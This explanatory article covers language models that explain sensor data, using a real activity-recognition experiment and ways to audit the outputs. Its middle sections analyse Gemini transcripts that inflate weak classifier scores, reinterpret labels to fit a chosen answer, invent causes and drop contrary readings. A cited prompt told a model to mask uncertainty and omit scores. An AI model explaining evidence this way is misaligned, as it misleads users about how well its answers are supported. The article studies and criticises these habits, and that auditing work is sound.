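# How language models explain noisy sensor data, and how to check their explanations

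## From sensor readings to a written explanation

Phones, watches and factory machines have sensors that record movement, sound, heart rate, temperature or vibration, often many times a second. Engineers have long written programs that turn these recordings into short labels such as "walking", "asleep" or "bearing fault". In the last few years, they have begun to add a final stage that uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. The model receives the readings in some form and writes a few sentences about what happened and why that is the likely explanation.

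The main uses are activity recognition (working out what a person is doing), health monitoring and machine diagnosis. For activity recognition, *TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to name a wearer's activity and describe the sensor patterns that support its answer. The model named the right activity 84% of the time, averaged over seven public datasets. For health monitoring, *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had language models write daily summaries for people with dementia, using vital signs, sleep and movement between rooms. For machine diagnosis, *SenTSR-Bench* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) assembled 110 vibration and temperature recordings from real equipment, with 330 questions about what went wrong, how it happened and what repair to try.

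### Six seconds at a kitchen sink

In an invented example of the stages, someone washes dishes for six seconds while wearing a watch with a microphone and an accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration along three axes. *Using LLMs for Late Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Activity Recognition* (Demirel, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) combines sound and motion labels, and the example follows its layout.

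The microphone takes 16,000 samples a second, and the accelerometer takes 50 on each axis. Software cuts the recordings into time steps, short windows that each get their own label. Here each time step lasts two seconds, so there are three. The sound windows lie end to end. The motion windows have the same midpoints but last four seconds, so each one overlaps the next by two seconds.

A per-step classifier is a small model that handles one kind of signal. At every time step, one classifier turns 32,000 sound samples into a few labels with scores, and another turns 600 motion values into a single label. The sequence of outputs from one classifier over time is called a stream.

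| Time step | Top sound labels and scores | Motion label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–2 s) | Water tap 0.38, Liquid 0.17, Speech 0.06 | standing |
| 2 (2–4 s) | Dishes 0.31, Scrape 0.22, Speech 0.05 | running |
| 3 (4–6 s) | Animal 0.12, Speech 0.11, Water 0.09 | not available |

Software pastes these rows into a prompt, the text that the language model receives, and adds an instruction to choose one of cooking, washing dishes, playing with pets or reading, and to explain the choice. The model might output "washing dishes" with the explanation "A tap runs, then dishes clatter. The 'running' label is probably a motion error, since the sounds suggest someone at a sink."

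This approach, called late fusion, combines the outputs of separate classifiers, rather than their raw signals, into one answer. An engineer can use existing classifiers, needs no large collection of joint sound and motion recordings, and can replace the motion model without retraining anything else. But the language model never receives the recordings. If each clatter coincided with a jerk of the wrist, that would be good evidence that the wearer was handling the dishes, but the table does not record whether they coincided. The survey *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism more generally, saying that late fusion often misses the deeper relations between signals.

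### Other ways of passing readings to a language model

Labels are one input format among several. The table shows what each would make of the same six seconds.

| Format | What the model might receive | What survives | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers as text | "0.02, −0.98, 0.11, …" | Every value, in order | Nothing, if the text fits; the model must do all the arithmetic |
| Summary statistics | "mean 0.98, standard deviation 0.21" | Level, spread, rhythm | Brief events and their order |
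| Classifier labels | "Dishes 0.31, Scrape 0.22" | A name and a score | Events outside the label list; the signal behind the name |
| Captions | "Someone is moving plates in a sink" | How the parts of a scene relate | Scores and rival readings |
| Learned encoder | A short list of vectors | Much of the signal's shape | Anything a human auditor could read |

Giving a language model the raw numbers keeps all the data, but there can be too many for the model to handle at once. In *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition*, Siam, Showmik and colleagues (2025) used windows of 200 samples on nine channels, or 1,800 numbers, with a model that they describe as limited to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model handles text). At three tokens per number, one window would take 5,400 tokens, which is over the limit. Li, Deldari and colleagues (2024) also point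 out in *SensorLLM* that software built to split words treats consecutive numbers as unrelated pieces and loses their order in time.

Newer models accept much longer prompts but still often get the arithmetic wrong. In *WearableQA*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 up to 500 days of a person's daily wearable measurements as rows of text, with ten-option questions about them. The model answered 51.2% correctly. Changing the layout of the text made little difference (between 49.9% and 51.5%), and a table with added summary statistics reached 51.9%. When the model could run Python code on the same rows, accuracy rose to 71.3%. Most of the gain came on questions that need calculation, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 72.9%. A raw accelerometer trace would probably be harder than these daily figures.

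Summary statistics do some of that calculation in advance. Siam and colleagues use the mean, standard deviation and range of each axis, plus measures of how the signal's energy is spread across frequencies. A single clatter is lost in such an average. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for longer windows, where trends become steadier but brief events become harder to see.

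The dementia summaries show how much the format of the data can matter. The four models that Shukla and colleagues tried mentioned between 0% and 2.1% of the abnormal vital signs when given raw readings as text, and between 18.8% and 36.7% when given summary statistics. Part of that improvement came from ordinary software, which had already flagged the abnormal values in the statistics. The omissions were hard to notice from the prose alone. One model's summaries of the raw readings scored 4 out of 5 for clarity but mentioned no abnormal readings.

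The same study got its best result, 45.7%, with plots. But it gave the plots to a stronger model and drew the clinical thresholds on them, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of using plots. Lee and colleagues used the same model for plots and text, and plots did far worse than text, at 34% to 37%.

Captions can be free text or filled templates. A trained captioning model writes a free sentence, such as the one about plates in a sink, which mentions a person, some objects and a place without a score for any of them. Li and colleagues instead fill templates from computed trends, producing captions such as "the data rose for a total of 1.4 seconds". Because these templates describe only trends in the data, they will not invent a sink, but they also will not identify a real one.

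A learned encoder is a neural network that converts the signal into vectors, lists of numbers that the language model processes much as it processes words. Rastogi and colleagues compress each window into eight vectors. The approach works well where there is data to train the encoder. SLIP, the encoder-based system in *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (2026), answered questions about signals more accurately than two competing systems of similar size on all four test sets. The drawback is that an auditor can't read the vectors the way they can read "Animal 0.12" in a label-based prompt.

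### Where the noise comes from

Classifiers mislabel windows partly because the same activity can produce different signals. Bian and colleagues list the device's position and orientation, clothing, body build, and fatigue as sources of this variation. The boundaries between activities are also unclear, so a window that covers the end of rinsing and the start of drying has no single right label.

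A second source of error is a label list that lacks the true event. The classifier of Demirel and colleagues could return only six motions (walking, running, standing, bending over, standing up and sitting down), and scrubbing a pan is not among them. Many classifiers produce scores that must add up to one, so with this list they would divide the total among six wrong labels, and one of those may score high. The output would not show that the correct label was missing. The list of final answers can have the same gap. If the wearer had been descaling a kettle, none of the four options would have been right.

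When windows overlap, one error can produce several wrong labels. Siam and colleagues move their 200-sample window forward 20 samples at a time, so every sample falls into ten windows. One knock of the wrist against the counter could then yield ten "running" labels in a row, which look like ten separate observations. Readings that share a source of error are dependent, and they provide less evidence than the same number of independent readings.

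Sensor streams also have gaps, because people take a watch off to shower or charge it, forget to put it back on, or own one that malfunctions. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which released over 67 million hours of phone and watch data, describes such gaps as the norm. Apple's HealthKit, the software that collected the data, does not record them explicitly, so an hour without steps may mean that the wearer sat still or that the watch lay on a table. The researchers had to write rules to guess which had happened.

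Finally, there are the scores. It is tempting to take "Dishes 0.31" as a 31% chance that the sound was dishes. That holds only if the classifier has good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives the formal condition for a yes-or-no label:

c(x) = E[y | c(x)]

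Here x is the signal, c(x) is the score, and y is 1 if the label is true and 0 otherwise. Among all signals that get a score of 0.31, the label should be true for 31%. *Project Hermes* (2026) gives the example of a system that fails this test by reporting 0.90 for events that occur 60% of the time.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts outputs into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages those gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs. In *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (2026), which tests Jev, an activity recogniser that works without task-specific training, this error was 0.25, 0.35 and 0.13 on three datasets. Jev's top probability averaged 0.37, 0.58 and 0.30, but its answers were right 11%, 24% and 17% of the time. Standard corrections may not help much. *UAC*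 (2025), which proposes a new method for recognising gestures from motion sensors, reports that no existing method it tried significantly improved calibration on that task.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. If dishes clatter in 5% of all time steps, a tagger that returns "Dishes 0.05" at every step is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about when the clattering occurs.

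### Weak, contradictory and missing evidence

The kitchen table contains all three conditions, and they call for different treatment.

A reading is weak evidence when it would be about as likely under one answer as under another. The sound labels at step 3 are weak evidence because "Animal" leads "Speech" by only 0.01, and a tagger with scores this close might produce the same list for a dog, a tap or a creaking cupboard. The labels should therefore change the answer very little.

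Evidence is contradictory when readings that would each be credible alone support different answers. At step 2, the sound labels indicate that the wearer is near dishes, while the motion label indicates running. Averaging the two into mild uncertainty would hide the useful fact that one classifier has probably failed. Which one is more likely to have failed depends on how often each makes this kind of mistake, and the prompt does not include that information.

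Evidence is missing when there is no reading at all, as with motion at step 3. A missing motion reading does not mean the person was still, and Demirel and colleagues had to state this explicitly in their prompt. However, a gap can itself be evidence. If people take their watches off to shower, a missing reading at seven in the morning makes a shower slightly more likely. Schuetz and colleagues account for this when they test methods for filling gaps, treating gaps that result from sleep or exercise separately from random gaps.

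### Correct, supported, faithful

A person can check the output of such a system for three properties. The answer is correct if it matches what happened. The explanation is supported if its claims follow from the readings the model was given, and it is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Having one of these properties does not guarantee either of the others.

Suppose a model's output is "washing dishes, clearing up after a meal with guests". The person was washing dishes, and there may well have been guests, but no reading shows whether there were. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, use the term epistemic overreach for an explanation that implies more than the available readings can justify, even if nothing in it is plainly false. In their study of unusual days in students' phone and wearable data, models often described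 the change in behaviour correctly but attributed it to stress or fatigue that no sensor had measured.

Suppose the wearer was actually rinsing paint trays. A tap ran and metal clattered. The explanation matches the labels and its conclusion follows naturally from them, so it is supported even though the answer is wrong. Fixing this error would require changing the classifiers or the list of answers, and rewording the prompt would not help.

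Faithfulness is harder to judge from the explanation alone. Suppose the prompt includes a worked example whose answer is "washing dishes", and the model would have repeated that answer whatever the sound labels were. Its explanation still cites the tap and the dishes. The answer is correct and the cited readings support it, but the model didn't use them to produce it.

Something similar may happen with real data. Lee and colleagues asked models how strongly two of a person's signals moved together. For pairs related almost by definition, such as steps and active energy use, GPT-5.4 was right 63% of the time. For pairs that moved together just as strongly but whose link the model had to find in the data, such as resting heart rate and stress, it was right 15% of the time. The second group was small, so the 15% figure is rough, but the gap is wide. Many of the right answers on steps and energy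 probably came more from general knowledge than from the person's record. An explanation that pointed to matching rises and falls in the daily figures could therefore be true of the data and still give the wrong reason for the answer. Comparing the explanation with the readings would not reveal this, so an auditor has to change the readings and see whether the answer changes.

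## How a wrong explanation is assembled from classifier mistakes

The kitchen-sink example follows the layout of a real experiment that Demirel and colleagues at Apple presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Their paper prints five full examples, each with the readings that the language model received and the explanation that it wrote, so anyone auditing the explanations can check them line by line against the readings. Two of the five answers are wrong, and a third includes a setting that no sensor recorded.

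### The experiment

Demirel and colleagues took their clips from Ego4D, a public collection of video from head-mounted cameras. They searched the written descriptions of the videos for everyday activities, picked out 20-second clips and checked each one by hand. This gave them ten clips for each of twelve activities: cooking, vacuuming, doing laundry, washing dishes, playing soccer, playing basketball, working out, eating, reading, watching TV, using a computer and playing with pets.

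The 120 clips come from fewer than 120 videos. All ten soccer clips come from one video, and the ten basketball clips come from two. Clips from the same video share a microphone and a setting, so they are not independent. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the result on many random resamples of the data. If they resampled clips individually, the intervals are too narrow.

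For each clip, the language model received nine time steps with three streams of text. A sound tagger, VGGish, supplied its five highest-scoring labels for every two seconds of audio. A captioning model, CLAP, supplied one sentence about the same two seconds. A motion classifier with six possible labels supplied the third stream, using data from a sensor on the wearer's head. Some runs added a fourth stream of extra context, such as whether the person was indoors and how hard their heart was working. The researchers invented this context for the experiment, so its benefit is only weak evidence of what a good extra sensor might add.

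The researchers used two language models for the reasoning: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("Qwen-32B"). Both are from 2025, and newer models may handle the same readings differently. In the closed-set runs, the model had to choose from twelve activities listed in the prompt, while in the open-ended runs it could name any activity. The researchers report closed-set results with one worked example in the prompt ("one-shot") and with none ("zero-shot"), but open-ended results only with the example.

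### What each stream contributed

The table gives accuracy in the closed-set, one-shot runs, with 95% intervals in brackets. Guessing at random would give 8.3%.

| Streams in the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, sound labels, motion and invented context | 68% (59–76) | 56% (47–65) |
| Captions, sound labels and motion | 63% (55–72) | 51% (43–60) |
| Captions only | 60% (50–69) | 52% (43–61) |
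| Sound labels only | 41% (32–50) | 42% (33–51) |
| Motion only | 13% (8–20) | 13% (8–20) |

Most of the models' accuracy came from the captions. When the other two real streams were added, Gemini got four more of the 120 clips right and Qwen-32B got one fewer. In the open-ended runs, Qwen-32B scored 53% with captions alone and 46% with all three streams. The intervals overlap in all these comparisons, so the experiment does not establish whether the extra streams helped or hurt overall.

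Motion labels alone were close to useless. Gemini got 16 of the 120 clips right with them, where guessing would get about 10. We can work out how often a model gave each answer from its precision (the share of its "workout" answers that were right, for example) and recall (the share of real workouts that it found). Gemini answered "workout" for more than 80 clips, while Qwen-32B answered "vacuum cleaning" for at least 80. Both models received the same labels, so their different answers came mostly from the models, not the readings. Soccer was a partial exception. From motion labels alone, Gemini found four of the ten soccer clips and Qwen-32B found three, while neither found any from sound labels alone.

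By the same arithmetic, both models wrongly answered "playing with pets" more often when they were given sound labels and motion data as well as captions. Gemini's errors rose from about 4 clips to about 8, and Qwen-32B's from about 3 to about 7. The sound labels are probably the cause, since with labels alone Gemini made this mistake about 13 times and Qwen-32B about 12. The paper has no run with captions and labels but without motion, which would have shown whether the labels were responsible. The added data did help Gemini recognize workouts. It found six of the ten with all three streams, up from three with captions alone.

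### A workout explained as playing with pets

In one of the printed examples, Gemini explained a workout as playing with pets. The table condenses what the model received. A dash means the label was not among the top five.

| Time step | Highest sound label | "Animal" | "Snort" | Gist of the caption | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Animal, tied with Speech | 0.13 | – | a horse walking | stand up |
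| 2 | Tearing, 0.30 | – | – | rubbing a surface | stand up |
| 3 | Thunk, 0.15 | – | – | moving objects | stand up |
| 4 | Inside, small room, 0.19 | – | 0.05 | a person breathing | stand up |
| 5 | Inside, small room, 0.16 | – | – | shuffling some wood | bend over |
| 6 | Snort, 0.51 | – | 0.51 | rubbing and breathing | bend over |
| 7 | Animal, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | walking, a door | bend over |
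| 8 | Snort, 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | walking, then stopping | bend over |
| 9 | Snort, 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.34 | heavy breathing, a door | bend over |

Gemini first wrote that the audio "strongly indicates" an animal, citing the "Animal" label at steps 1, 7, 8 and 9, where the scores range from 0.04 to 0.13. It then called "Snort" the most notable label, with high probability at steps 6 to 9. That description fits steps 6, 8 and 9, but the score at step 7 is 0.06.

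The argument depends mostly on the word "Snort", which in everyday English suggests a horse or a pig. But the tagger's labels have the same names as those in AudioSet, Google's catalogue of sound categories. Google's *Breathing* page lists "Snort" under human respiratory sounds, next to "Gasp" and "Pant", and defines it as a single hard breath out through the nose. On that definition, steps 6, 8 and 9 are evidence of someone breathing hard, and three of the captions also mention breathing. The prompt gave Gemini the word without the definition.

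The label may also be unreliable. On Google's *Snort* page, only 4 of 10 sampled clips with that label contained the sound. This is a very small sample and doesn't measure the tagger's accuracy, but a tagger trained on such clips might well attach "Snort" to other noises.

Gemini dismissed the caption about a horse as a probable mistake because the scene was indoors, but still counted the "Animal" and "Clip-clop" labels from the same two seconds as evidence of an animal. The captioner and the tagger had processed the same sound, so if the caption was wrong, the labels were probably wrong for the same reason. No label or caption in the clip names a dog, a cat or any other household pet.

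Gemini then interpreted all the other classifier outputs as signs of someone playing with a pet. It took rubbing as petting, breathing as active play, and "bend over" as stooping to the pet's level. It rejected "workout" on the ground that it would not account for the "prominent and consistent" animal sounds.

Gemini read "Snort" differently in another of the printed clips, a workout that it classified correctly. The label appears at seven of the nine steps and is the top label at step 8, with 0.44, and Gemini grouped it with "Gasp" and "Sigh" as strenuous breathing. That clip is easier, because "Gasp" reaches 0.70, "Sigh" reaches 0.79 and most of the captions mention heavy breathing. Context can reasonably change how one reads an ambiguous label, but in the pets example the context came from "Animal" scores of only 0.13 and below. A careful reader of the pets clip might have concluded that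 someone was indoors, bending and breathing hard, and that the activity was unclear.

### Basketball becomes tennis

In an open-ended run, Gemini explained a basketball clip as tennis. Four of the nine captions mention a ball, and the label "Basketball bounce" appears at steps 3, 8 and 9, with scores of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.11. Gemini called this label "high-probability" but used it only as evidence that someone was playing a ball game.

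Gemini based its choice on a single caption. At step 9 the captioner generated a caption about a tennis ball bouncing back and forth, and Gemini treated this as the most specific clue in the record. The caption was specific, but the same captioner had generated captions about a gravel pit at step 2 and a stream of water at step 5, and neither appeared in Gemini's explanation.

Once Gemini was considering tennis, it interpreted other labels as racket sounds. "Chop" scored 0.65 at step 5, the highest score in the clip, and Gemini took it to be a racket striking a ball. On its *Chop* page, Google defines the label as cutting wood or another solid with an ax or similar tool, and judged the label accurate for 2 of 10 sampled clips. Its *Basketball bounce* page gives 7 of 10 for that label, which named the right sport. These samples are also small, but they suggest that "Basketball bounce" deserved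 more weight than "Chop", the opposite of how Gemini weighted them.

The motion labels were "stand up" six times, "bend over" twice and "running" once. Gemini described this as a highly active person chasing a ball. The worked example in the prompt also has a single "running" label at step 2, but its explanation treats that label as an error because the person was opening a drawer.

Gemini's explanation leaves out one set of readings, the animal labels, which did not fit its story. "Animal" scored 0.07, 0.09 and 0.16 in this clip, and "Horse" and "Clip-clop" appeared at the last step. The 0.16 is higher than any "Animal" score in the workout that was explained as playing with pets.

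### Cooking in a food truck

The food-truck example is harder to judge because the main answer is right. The captions mention frying or sizzling at steps 1, 2 and 8, and the top three labels at step 8 are "Frying (food)", "Sizzle" and "Stir". "Vehicle" also appears at all nine steps, with scores between 0.05 and 0.22, and several captions mention a motor, a machine or a car.

Gemini combined frying and an engine into a single scene, "Cooking in a food truck". It suggested that the "Sliding door" labels could come from the truck's service window, and that the wearer's walking and standing fitted a confined space.

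The readings support part of this explanation. A tagger and a captioner both responded to a steady mechanical noise, and there probably was one, although they used the same microphone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sensors. But an extractor fan over a stove also makes a steady mechanical noise, and far more people cook under a fan than in a truck. Gemini's output included cooking outdoors as an alternative but not the possibility that the vehicle labels might be wrong, even though the prompt included a warning that the classifiers make mistakes.

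The paper gives Ego4D's label for the clip only as "cooking", which neither confirms nor rules out a food truck. The explanation goes beyond the evidence. The accuracy figures would not show this, because Demirel and colleagues scored open-ended answers by having Qwen-32B convert each one to the closest of the twelve activities. "Cooking in a food truck" would presumably become "cooking" and count as correct, and even "playing tennis" could become "playing basketball".

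### Four recurring moves

The same few moves produce all three of these explanations, and an auditor can look for them in any system of this kind.

Inflating weak scores is the easiest mistake to spot. Gemini used "strongly indicates" for animal scores of 0.13 or less and "high-probability" for basketball scores of 0.11 or less. It also inflated scores in a correct explanation, where it counted "Sizzle" at 0.05 as part of the strong support for cooking.

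A low score is not always weak evidence, though. Enrico G (2021), in *Yamnet class prediction score*, asked the developers of YAMNet, a sound tagger similar to VGGish, whether a score of 0.64 for "Speech" meant a 64% probability. Manoj Plakal replied for the developers that it did not. He added that scores for different labels may not be comparable, because each label has its own classifier and may use its own range. In its YAMNet documentation, TensorFlow advises users to set thresholds for each label with data from their own task. The same doubt applies to VGGish, and Demirel and colleagues do not report a calibration check.

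So 0.13 could in principle be a strong response for "Animal". Checking this requires a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the tagger gives that label when an animal is present than when none is. The printed clips provide only limited evidence. None of the five comes from the pets category, yet "Animal" is among the top five labels in 9 of their 45 time steps. A label that appears this often without a pet activity should have little effect on the answer. Either way, Gemini had no information that would justify the word "strongly".

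Language models also interpret ambiguous labels to fit the answer they have chosen. The explanations treated "Snort" as exertion in one workout and as an animal in the other, and "Chop" as a tennis stroke. This is hard to distinguish from good use of context, because a sensible person also uses clearer sounds to interpret an unclear one. The reasoning becomes circular when the chosen answer has no firm independent support and the explanation then counts the interpretation as evidence for it.

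The third is counting a nearly uninformative stream as corroboration. In all five explanations, Gemini wrote that the motion labels agreed with its answer.

| Gemini's answer | Motion labels in the nine time steps | How Gemini used them |
|---|---|---|
| Workout (correct) | 4 stand up, 3 bend over, 2 walking | Lifting a weight, then pacing between sets |
| Playing with pets (wrong) | 4 stand up, 5 bend over | Going up to an animal and bending down to it |
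| Cooking (correct) | 3 stand up, 3 bend over, 3 walking | Standing at a stove, reaching into a low cabinet |
| Cooking in a food truck (truck unverified) | 4 stand up, 5 walking | Moving around a small workspace |
| Playing tennis (wrong) | 6 stand up, 2 bend over, 1 running | Chasing a ball and crouching to hit it |

Labels that fit five different activities don't help much in telling them apart. The labels may also be wrong. In the basketball clip, "stand up" appears at five time steps in a row, which is ten seconds, much longer than it takes to get to one's feet. The classifier was probably using the label for something else, such as ordinary standing. Gemini interpreted it that way in the cooking explanation, but as athletic movement in the tennis one.

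Demirel and colleagues note that the model used motion labels in its reasoning for some correct answers. The transcripts show only that it mentioned the labels. Finding out whether they affected the answers needs a test, such as deleting the labels and running the prompt again.

In the last step, the model explains every error. Sometimes Gemini accepted a doubtful label and added something to the scene to account for it, as with the truck. At other times it called the label a mistake but supplied a cause that suited its answer. In the correctly classified workout, it attributed "Chewing" and "Crunch" to grunting, clenched teeth or equipment noise. These causes are possible, but no reading supports them. Some classifier errors have no interesting cause, so a model that fits every error into the scene will regularly describe things that did not happen. It is better to report such readings as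 unexplained than to drop them without comment, as Gemini did with the animal labels in the basketball clip, because omitting them hides evidence against the answer.

### How common the moves are

The researchers selected these five transcripts, all from Gemini. The transcripts show that the moves occur, but not how often. The accuracy figures do not help much in estimating the frequency, because a correct answer can come with an inflated explanation. The eight or so false "pets" answers suggest that the workout example was not a fluke, but the paper does not include the other explanations.

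Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest later work is by Yoon, Malekzadeh and colleagues (2026), who report that a single language model often fails to reason coherently across different sensors. They say this results in incomplete interpretations and a bias towards the model's prior assumptions. This bias resembles Gemini's tendency to answer "workout" when it had only motion labels.

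*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) describes a more loosely related experiment on driving. Researchers asked a language model to merge overlapping and conflicting detections from several sensors into one list of objects. The model resolved only 2.3% of the conflicts, while the researchers' own method resolved 91.7%. The original detections covered 92.5% of the real objects, but the model's merged list covered only 79.1%. The language model was a simple baseline, so a better prompt might have done better.

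Training a model to combine sources does not remove the difficulty either. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) trained a language model on text, audio and video together, then tested it. The model was right in 90% to 98% of cases where the sources agreed, but in only 17% to 59% where they conflicted. None of these three studies counted the moves in written explanations, so it is still unknown how often current models make them.

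### Whether the prompt encourages them

Gemini may have been following its prompt, which includes a warning that the classifiers are imperfect and an instruction to form a "more robust big picture" from all the time steps and sensors rather than "hyperfocus" on single labels. This is good advice if errors are scattered, because correct labels will outnumber a stray one. It is riskier when several labels share an error, or when a stream contains almost no information.

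Other parts of the prompt make the model more likely to write a tidy story. The model must reason about the sounds and movements that could have produced the labels, which encourages it to invent causes, and its explanation must combine the time steps consistently. In the closed-set runs, it must choose exactly one activity, and the prompt never includes the option to answer that the evidence is too weak.

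The worked example, about someone washing dishes, contains all four moves. Its reasoning describes labels with scores between 0.08 and 0.41 as "high-probability". It interprets repeated "stand up" labels as lifting dishes or shifting position at the sink. It explains a caption about cleaning with a hammer as probably caused by chopping food. It treats opening drawers and banging pots as preparation for washing the dishes, so that all 18 seconds form one activity.

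Gemini's explanations resemble this example closely, with nearly the same opening sentence and some of the same headings, including "Activity Selection". The model probably picked up some of the example's reasoning along with its format. But the similar wording is only weak evidence that the example caused the inflated scores. Language models may inflate scores without any example, and the paper includes no explanations that are clearly from zero-shot runs.

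With all three streams, Gemini's accuracy was 60% without the example and 63% with it. With sound labels alone, its accuracy was 49% without the example and 41% with it, though the intervals overlap. Neither comparison measures how the model described its evidence.

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a study of clinical data, gives some reason to suspect that the example affects how sure the model sounds. In the study, a language model made predictions about patients and stated its confidence, which averaged 0.856 without worked examples and 0.937 with them. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70%, so some increase in confidence was justified. But with or without examples, the model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. For the patients who were hardest for a conventional statistical model to classify, its accuracy with examples was about 54%, yet its confidence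 was still 0.934. Examples can apparently set how sure a model sounds regardless of the case. However, the study measured numerical confidence, and the prompts here produced written arguments.

Prompts can also let the model report uncertainty instead of describing the data. *FusionAudio-1.2M* (2025) used a language model to merge sound tags, captions and other descriptions into one caption for each recording. It instructed the model to return a fixed "uncertain" message if the sources conflicted severely, or if the tags had low scores and contradicted the other information. But for milder doubts, the instructions were to use cautious wording rather than state the uncertainty openly, and never to mention the scores. Readers of those captions would have trouble telling a weak source from a strong one.

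To find out how much the prompt matters, a researcher could run the same 120 clips through several versions of it. The versions would either include or omit the request for a big picture, and either allow or not allow the answer "cannot tell". They would also have no worked example, the original one, or a rewritten one that describes scores accurately and leaves some labels unexplained. Testing every combination would take 12 prompts and 1,440 explanations per model, which is manageable.

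Raters who do not know which prompt produced an explanation would then count the moves in it. They could start from the scheme in *When Scaling Fails* (2026), which grades each sound that a model mentions in its reasoning. The scheme distinguishes sounds that were present and necessary for the answer, sounds that the model invented or misidentified, irrelevant sounds that it used as support, and irrelevant sounds that it mentioned only in passing. Raters would need to add a category for inflated scores. They would also need a reliable description of what was audible in each clip, which Ego4D's activity labels do not provide.

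With 120 clips per prompt, a move that appears in about half of the explanations would have to become roughly 13 percentage points more or less common for us to distinguish the change from chance. Comparing the same clips under each prompt would lower that threshold somewhat, but clips that share a video would raise it.

The count should include the answers as well as the wording, because a rewritten example might lead the model to describe its evidence as weak while still answering "playing with pets" just as often. If the false "pets" answers fell along with the inflated language, the original example was probably contributing to the wrong answers as well. If both stayed the same under every prompt, the problem would come from the model, and better instructions would not be enough to fix it.

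## Calculating what the readings support

In the workout clip, Gemini wrote that the sounds "strongly" indicated an animal. To judge whether "strongly" is justified, an auditor needs to know how much the labels should change the probability of an animal. The standard for this is a reference posterior, which is the probability of each answer given the readings, calculated with an explicit statistical model.

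The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which for two hypotheses is:

odds after the readings = odds before the readings × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio compares two activities, rather than the presence and absence of a sound. When readings are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. A reading with a positive logarithm favours one activity, a reading with a negative logarithm favours the other, and a reading with a logarithm of zero favours neither. The final odds convert to a probability as odds ÷ (1 + odds).

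### Choosing the hypotheses and the prior

The auditor starts by listing the possible answers and giving each a prior, its probability before any readings arrive. Demirel and colleagues used equal numbers of clips of each activity, so even odds between "workout" and "playing with pets" are right for their test, though they would be wrong for a watch worn by someone who has no pet. The language model's prompt should include the same prior. Otherwise its answer may differ from the reference posterior only because it started from a different prior.

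With two hypotheses, the probabilities must add up to 100% even if the person was doing neither activity. Adding "something else" to the list fixes this. It leaves the odds between pets and workout unchanged but lowers the probability of both.

### From labels to likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratios come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier gives each label during each true activity. Building one requires recordings whose true activity is known. The counts below are invented, but the totals match the ten clips of nine time steps that Demirel and colleagues had for each activity.

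| True activity | "Snort" is the top label | Another label is on top | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with pets | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Workout | 3 | 87 | 90 |

"Snort" is the top label in 10% of the pets steps and 3.3% of the workout steps, so it favours pets 3 to 1. The workout row matters as much as the pets row because, as *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) stresses, the value of a cue depends on how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. If "Snort" were also the top label in 10% of the workout steps (9 of 90), the ratio would be 1, and no number of "Snort" labels would help separate the two activities.

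It is easy to divide by the total number of "Snort" steps by mistake, but the resulting share depends on the mix of activities in the labelled data. Of the 12 "Snort" steps in the table, 9 came from pets, or 75%. With ten times as many workout steps and the same error rates, that share would fall to 23%, while the likelihood ratio would still be 3. *Fusing image representations for classification using support vector machines* (2012) gives a formula that uses such shares but divides out the prior once for each classifier, because otherwise the prior would be counted again with each added classifier.

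In *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012), Simpson, Roberts and colleagues applied the same idea to volunteers who sorted telescope images into possible supernovae and other objects. Their model estimates a confusion matrix for each volunteer and multiplies the matching probabilities. An extended version lets each matrix change over time, which would also suit a sensor classifier whose performance shifts after a software update.

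### Why a score of 0.5 is not a likelihood ratio

An engineer might want to skip the confusion matrix and use the classifier's scores directly. But even a well-calibrated score is a probability that already includes how common the label was in the calibration data. Recovering the likelihood ratio means dividing that prior out:

likelihood ratio = [score ÷ (1 − score)] ÷ [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)]

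The base rate is the share of time steps in the calibration data for which the label is true. A score of 0.5 gives odds of 1. If the base rate is 5%, the likelihood ratio is 19, which is strong evidence for the label. If the base rate is 50%, the ratio is 1 and the score is not evidence either way. If the base rate is 90%, the ratio is 1/9 and the score is evidence against the label.

*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues, 2025) follows this procedure to help investigators work out what a phone's owner was doing. It trains a model on stored phone records such as step counts, calibrates the model's scores, converts them to odds and divides those by the odds in the training data. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) gets the same result by assuming equal priors when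 fitting the calibration, which makes the division unnecessary.

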